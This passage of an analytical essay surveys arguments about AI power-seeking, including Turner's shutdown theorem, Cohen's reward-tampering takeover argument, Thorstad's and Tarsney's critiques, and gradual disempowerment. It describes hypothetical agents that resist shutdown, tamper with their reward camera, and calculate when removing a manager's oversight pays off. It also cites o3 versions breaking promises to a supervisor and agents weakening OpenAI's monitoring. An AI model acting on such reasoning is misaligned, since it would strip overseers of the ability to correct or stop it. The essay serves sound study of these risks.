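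The theorem compares the places where an agent could end up. Suppose it can settle in one of three final states, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards for them are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward avoids shutdown in the other four. If there were 999 alternatives, shutdown would be best in one of every 1,000 orders. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabeled copy of another, then at least as many ways of reassigning the rewards favor the larger set as favor the smaller one.

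Whether reshaping an environment amounts to a takeover depends on the planning horizon. In the paper's main example, an agent that counts only the next reward is equally likely to go towards many options or few, if the rewards are independent and identically distributed. An agent that also counts later rewards tends to go where it has more options.

The proof covers agents that choose perfectly in finite, fully visible environments, whereas trained systems choose imperfectly and see only part of the world. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't yet understand when seeking this kind of power takes power away from others. Seeking it can be harmless, as when a robot avoids breaking a vase because it couldn't undo the damage. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that agents with very long horizons will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

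### Securing the reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach a more alarming conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, without assuming that an agent's goals are arbitrary. They argue that even if designers reward exactly what they want, the agent can still conclude that its goal is the reward itself rather than what the reward stands for.

The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short account of the argument, uses the example of a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display and passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience so far fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper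 with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, which rules out the first hypothesis. From then on, the agent gets the most reward by controlling what the camera sees.

In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
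2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis that its designers intended.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs little.
5. The agent can act in enough ways that some plan would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. It can beat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs the test. Suppose it gives the camera hypothesis a 1% chance, running the test loses 1 unit of reward, and control of the camera would add 0.5 units per step. Testing is then worthwhile if the agent plans more than 200 steps ahead. But for a chess program, which can do little except move pieces, the hypothesis that winning brings reward is far simpler than one about a computer on Earth whose score somebody could tamper with. If the program gave the second hypothesis one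 chance in a billion, the same test would be worthwhile only over more than 2 billion steps. Cohen agrees that the third assumption fails for chess and that sufficiently myopic agents shouldn't behave this way.

Under the last two assumptions, tampering becomes a takeover. People would switch off an agent they caught covering its camera, so it has to make sure they can't before it covers the camera. It also has no natural point at which to stop adding protection. Over a million steps with a maximum reward of 1 each, cutting the risk of losing everything from one in a million to one in ten million adds 0.9 to the expected total. An agent that values only reward would use any amount of energy for this, including energy people need to grow food.

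Other AI systems might not help people resist. Cohen argues that if they also seek reward, the stronger agent could offer to secure their reward too, and they would have no reason to refuse.

Designers could try showing the agent examples of tampering while pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". Cohen replies that the agent could then adopt the hypothesis that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody presses the button. He thinks it is worth studying whether such tricks could make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent never considers it. Cohen and colleagues also discuss other possible solutions, including myopia and training agents to imitate people, and have concerns about each.

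Alex Turner, lead author of the theorem on power, has questioned whether trained agents aim for reward. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward, much as a breeder selects dogs, and the resulting agent may have no concept of reward. Cohen replies that an agent that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what to aim for, and that it could tamper with this evidence. The later versions of o3, which adapted to what they believed about their grader, lend Cohen's argument some support, though following a grader differs from tampering with it.

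Of the five systems, the feed and the assistant form no hypotheses about where their scores come from. The scheduling and logistics agents might, but their owners could still stop them, so the sixth assumption fails. If Cohen is right, these agents' good behavior would be little evidence that they are safe, because he expects an agent that can't yet win to avoid anything that would get it switched off. This also makes his argument hard to test, because until an agent is strong enough to win, we would see much the same behavior whether he is right or agents are safe.

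### How far agents would go

Even if power would be useful to an agent, the agent may not seek it, or may seek only some of it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad compares power to money, which would help him with many of his goals. He likes to receive a salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

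Greater control over people would raise the scores of all five systems, so Goal Realization holds even for the feed. The scheduling and logistics agents also pursue such control, but only as far as their tasks require. Even the fifth agent has captured only the people who assess it. To disempower humanity, it would need a reason to go further and the ability to defeat everyone else. Cohen's agent has such a reason, because tiny gains in the security of its reward outweigh everything else. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping" and asks why we should expect training to produce it.

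He argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't help, since it is mainly about avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown would make a catastrophic agent harder to stop, but the theorem doesn't show that agents will pursue catastrophic ends. This is correct, though an agent with a harmless goal would also be a problem if it resisted shutdown, because its developer could no longer correct it.

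Another objection concerns how the theorem counts states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with 998 harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, and leave two alternatives. One of the harmless states has the highest reward in 99.8% of possible rankings of the states, so by the same reasoning almost every agent would choose to count sheep. Either designers can remove the danger easily, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second conclusion.

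He also doubts that it matters what an agent would do if its rewards were reshuffled. A man who helps an old woman across the street would rob her if the values he places on the two outcomes were swapped, but that doesn't mean he could easily have grown up with those values. This is a strong objection to reading the theorem as a probability that AI will seek power, but it doesn't settle what training does produce. Companies don't pick objectives like clicks and filled shifts at random, but they don't pick them to keep people in control either.

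Thorstad is less convincing on language models. He discusses Russell's scenario of an AI system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumors so it can run more trials. Thorstad expects capable systems to understand that nobody wants this. As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect all living humans with tumors to speed up its research, and it refused on moral grounds.

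The refusal is good evidence that the model understood what people want, but much weaker evidence of what a model would do after long training on a score. The late version of o3, for example, usually broke its promise to a supervisor when it believed its grader rewarded finishing the task. Still, Thorstad's case rests only partly on what a chatbot says it would do. He is right that no known example of a misgeneralized goal comes close to disempowering humanity, and that people who expect agents to go that far need to give evidence. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 don't provide that evidence, since nothing suggests they sought lasting control.

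### What convergence can predict

Tarsney defends a more modest version of instrumental convergence. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities over those outcomes, that it can bring about. He then imagines choosing the agent's goals at random, without favoring any outcome. If one option lets the agent do everything a second option allows and more, the agent is more likely to take the first. If the first option extends the agent's range in every direction, as extra money might, the agent will almost certainly take it and would even accept a small risk to get it.

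Real options are usually harder to compare. Suppose the logistics agent considers four possible outcomes for next year's supplies. A contract with several independent suppliers would let it rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. An exclusive contract would let it raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to 50%, leaving each of the others at about 17%.

| What the agent needs | Chance of success with independent suppliers | Chance of success with an exclusive contract |
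|---|---|---|
| To avoid the one bad outcome | 100% | 83% |
| To get the one good outcome | 33% | 50% |

Both contracts give the agent power, so we can't predict which one it will sign just from knowing that it seeks power. Tarsney uses an example like this to prove that we can't use any complete ranking of options by power to predict the choices of agents whose goals we know almost nothing about.

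Tarsney makes an exception for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would do well whatever its goals were, so most agents would find such power attractive. He expects convergence to predict much less in a world like today's, where even the most powerful can't hope for near-absolute power and pursuing power is very risky.

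The scheduling agent faces such a risk. Suppose it could fill 100 shifts a week but fills only 97 because the manager sometimes overrules it. Over 50 weeks, it fills 4,850 shifts if it leaves her alone and 5,000 if it takes away her ability to interfere. If the attempt fails, she switches the agent off and it fills none. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 97%. A longer horizon doesn't change that figure, because both totals grow in proportion.

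If the manager plans to shut down and replace the agent after ten weeks, the agent will fill only 970 shifts by cooperating, and trying to remove the manager's control becomes worthwhile at a 20% chance of success. This assumes that the agent's score counts only the shifts it fills itself. If the score counted every filled shift, the agent would lose nothing when an equally good system replaced it, but the threat of replacement wouldn't deter it from trying to remove the manager's control.

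In this example the agent can gain power only if the manager loses it, but that isn't always so. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested. Each of them has complete power over the order. People have to compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any system seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. About 60% of US GDP pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work instead, people lose their wages and therefore their influence as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Voters might try to protect their jobs through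 politics, but companies that profit from AI can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

None of this requires a system to have all four features of a takeover. Suppose every manufacturer runs a logistics agent like the one described earlier, and no agent tries to control anything beyond its own suppliers. A company that requires human approval for each order is slower than its competitors and loses business, so most companies drop the requirement. Fewer people then learn purchasing, because they expect agents to do it, and after some years no company could easily go back to human approval.

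People might even become richer in the process. If an economy grew tenfold while labor's share fell from 60% to 10%, workers would earn two-thirds more in total but have much less influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies such a loss of control as unintentional, with many systems contributing and no single defining event. Monitoring for a single misbehaving system could therefore miss it.

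This is a serious argument that a catastrophe could happen without a takeover, but it is mostly different from the argument in the six premises. Here, people lose influence because machines replace them, and no system has to gain from making people more predictable. The small effects of news feeds are little evidence for or against that. The two arguments overlap where Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to follow existing harmful incentives more effectively than people do. This resembles the suggestion by Ammann, one of their co-authors, that a whole economy could do the optimizing.

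Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In it, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he considers implausible given how people have reacted to earlier technologies. How people react will also depend on what they expect. A forecast of disempowerment could make itself false by leading people to prevent disempowerment, like the navigation app's forecast of a clear road.

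Kulveit and colleagues doubt that resistance will succeed, because the pressure on each institution spreads to the others that might protect it. Jedlička thinks the worst disruption may come from social conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist, and he doesn't claim that resistance will make the transition safe.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect slow adoption and continued human control. They argue that organizations take decades to adapt to a general-purpose technology, as factories did with electricity, and that adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep control, because unreliable systems are bad for business. A system would have to work reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, and much human work would become directing and checking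 AI. Rapid progress in what models can do doesn't by itself refute this argument, which is largely about how quickly organizations hand over decisions.

On this account, the logistics agent would start by ordering packaging and negotiate five-year contracts only after a long record of good results. Osogami proposes a similar formal rule. In its simplest form, regulators would let an agent take T consecutive actions without supervision only once they knew that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carried very low risk.

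Both safeguards work only if harm becomes visible during the trial. An agent that made suppliers dependent might look excellent at every stage, because deliveries would improve and costs would fall. Slow adoption gives people more time to notice the dependence, but they may still not want to act. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to hurt companies that keep close human oversight, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to hurt those that lose control of their systems.

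Companies could gather evidence on this disagreement. A manufacturer could run its purchasing without the agent for a month each year and record the cost. If the cost kept rising, the company would be losing its practical ability to switch the agent off, even if the agent never resisted.
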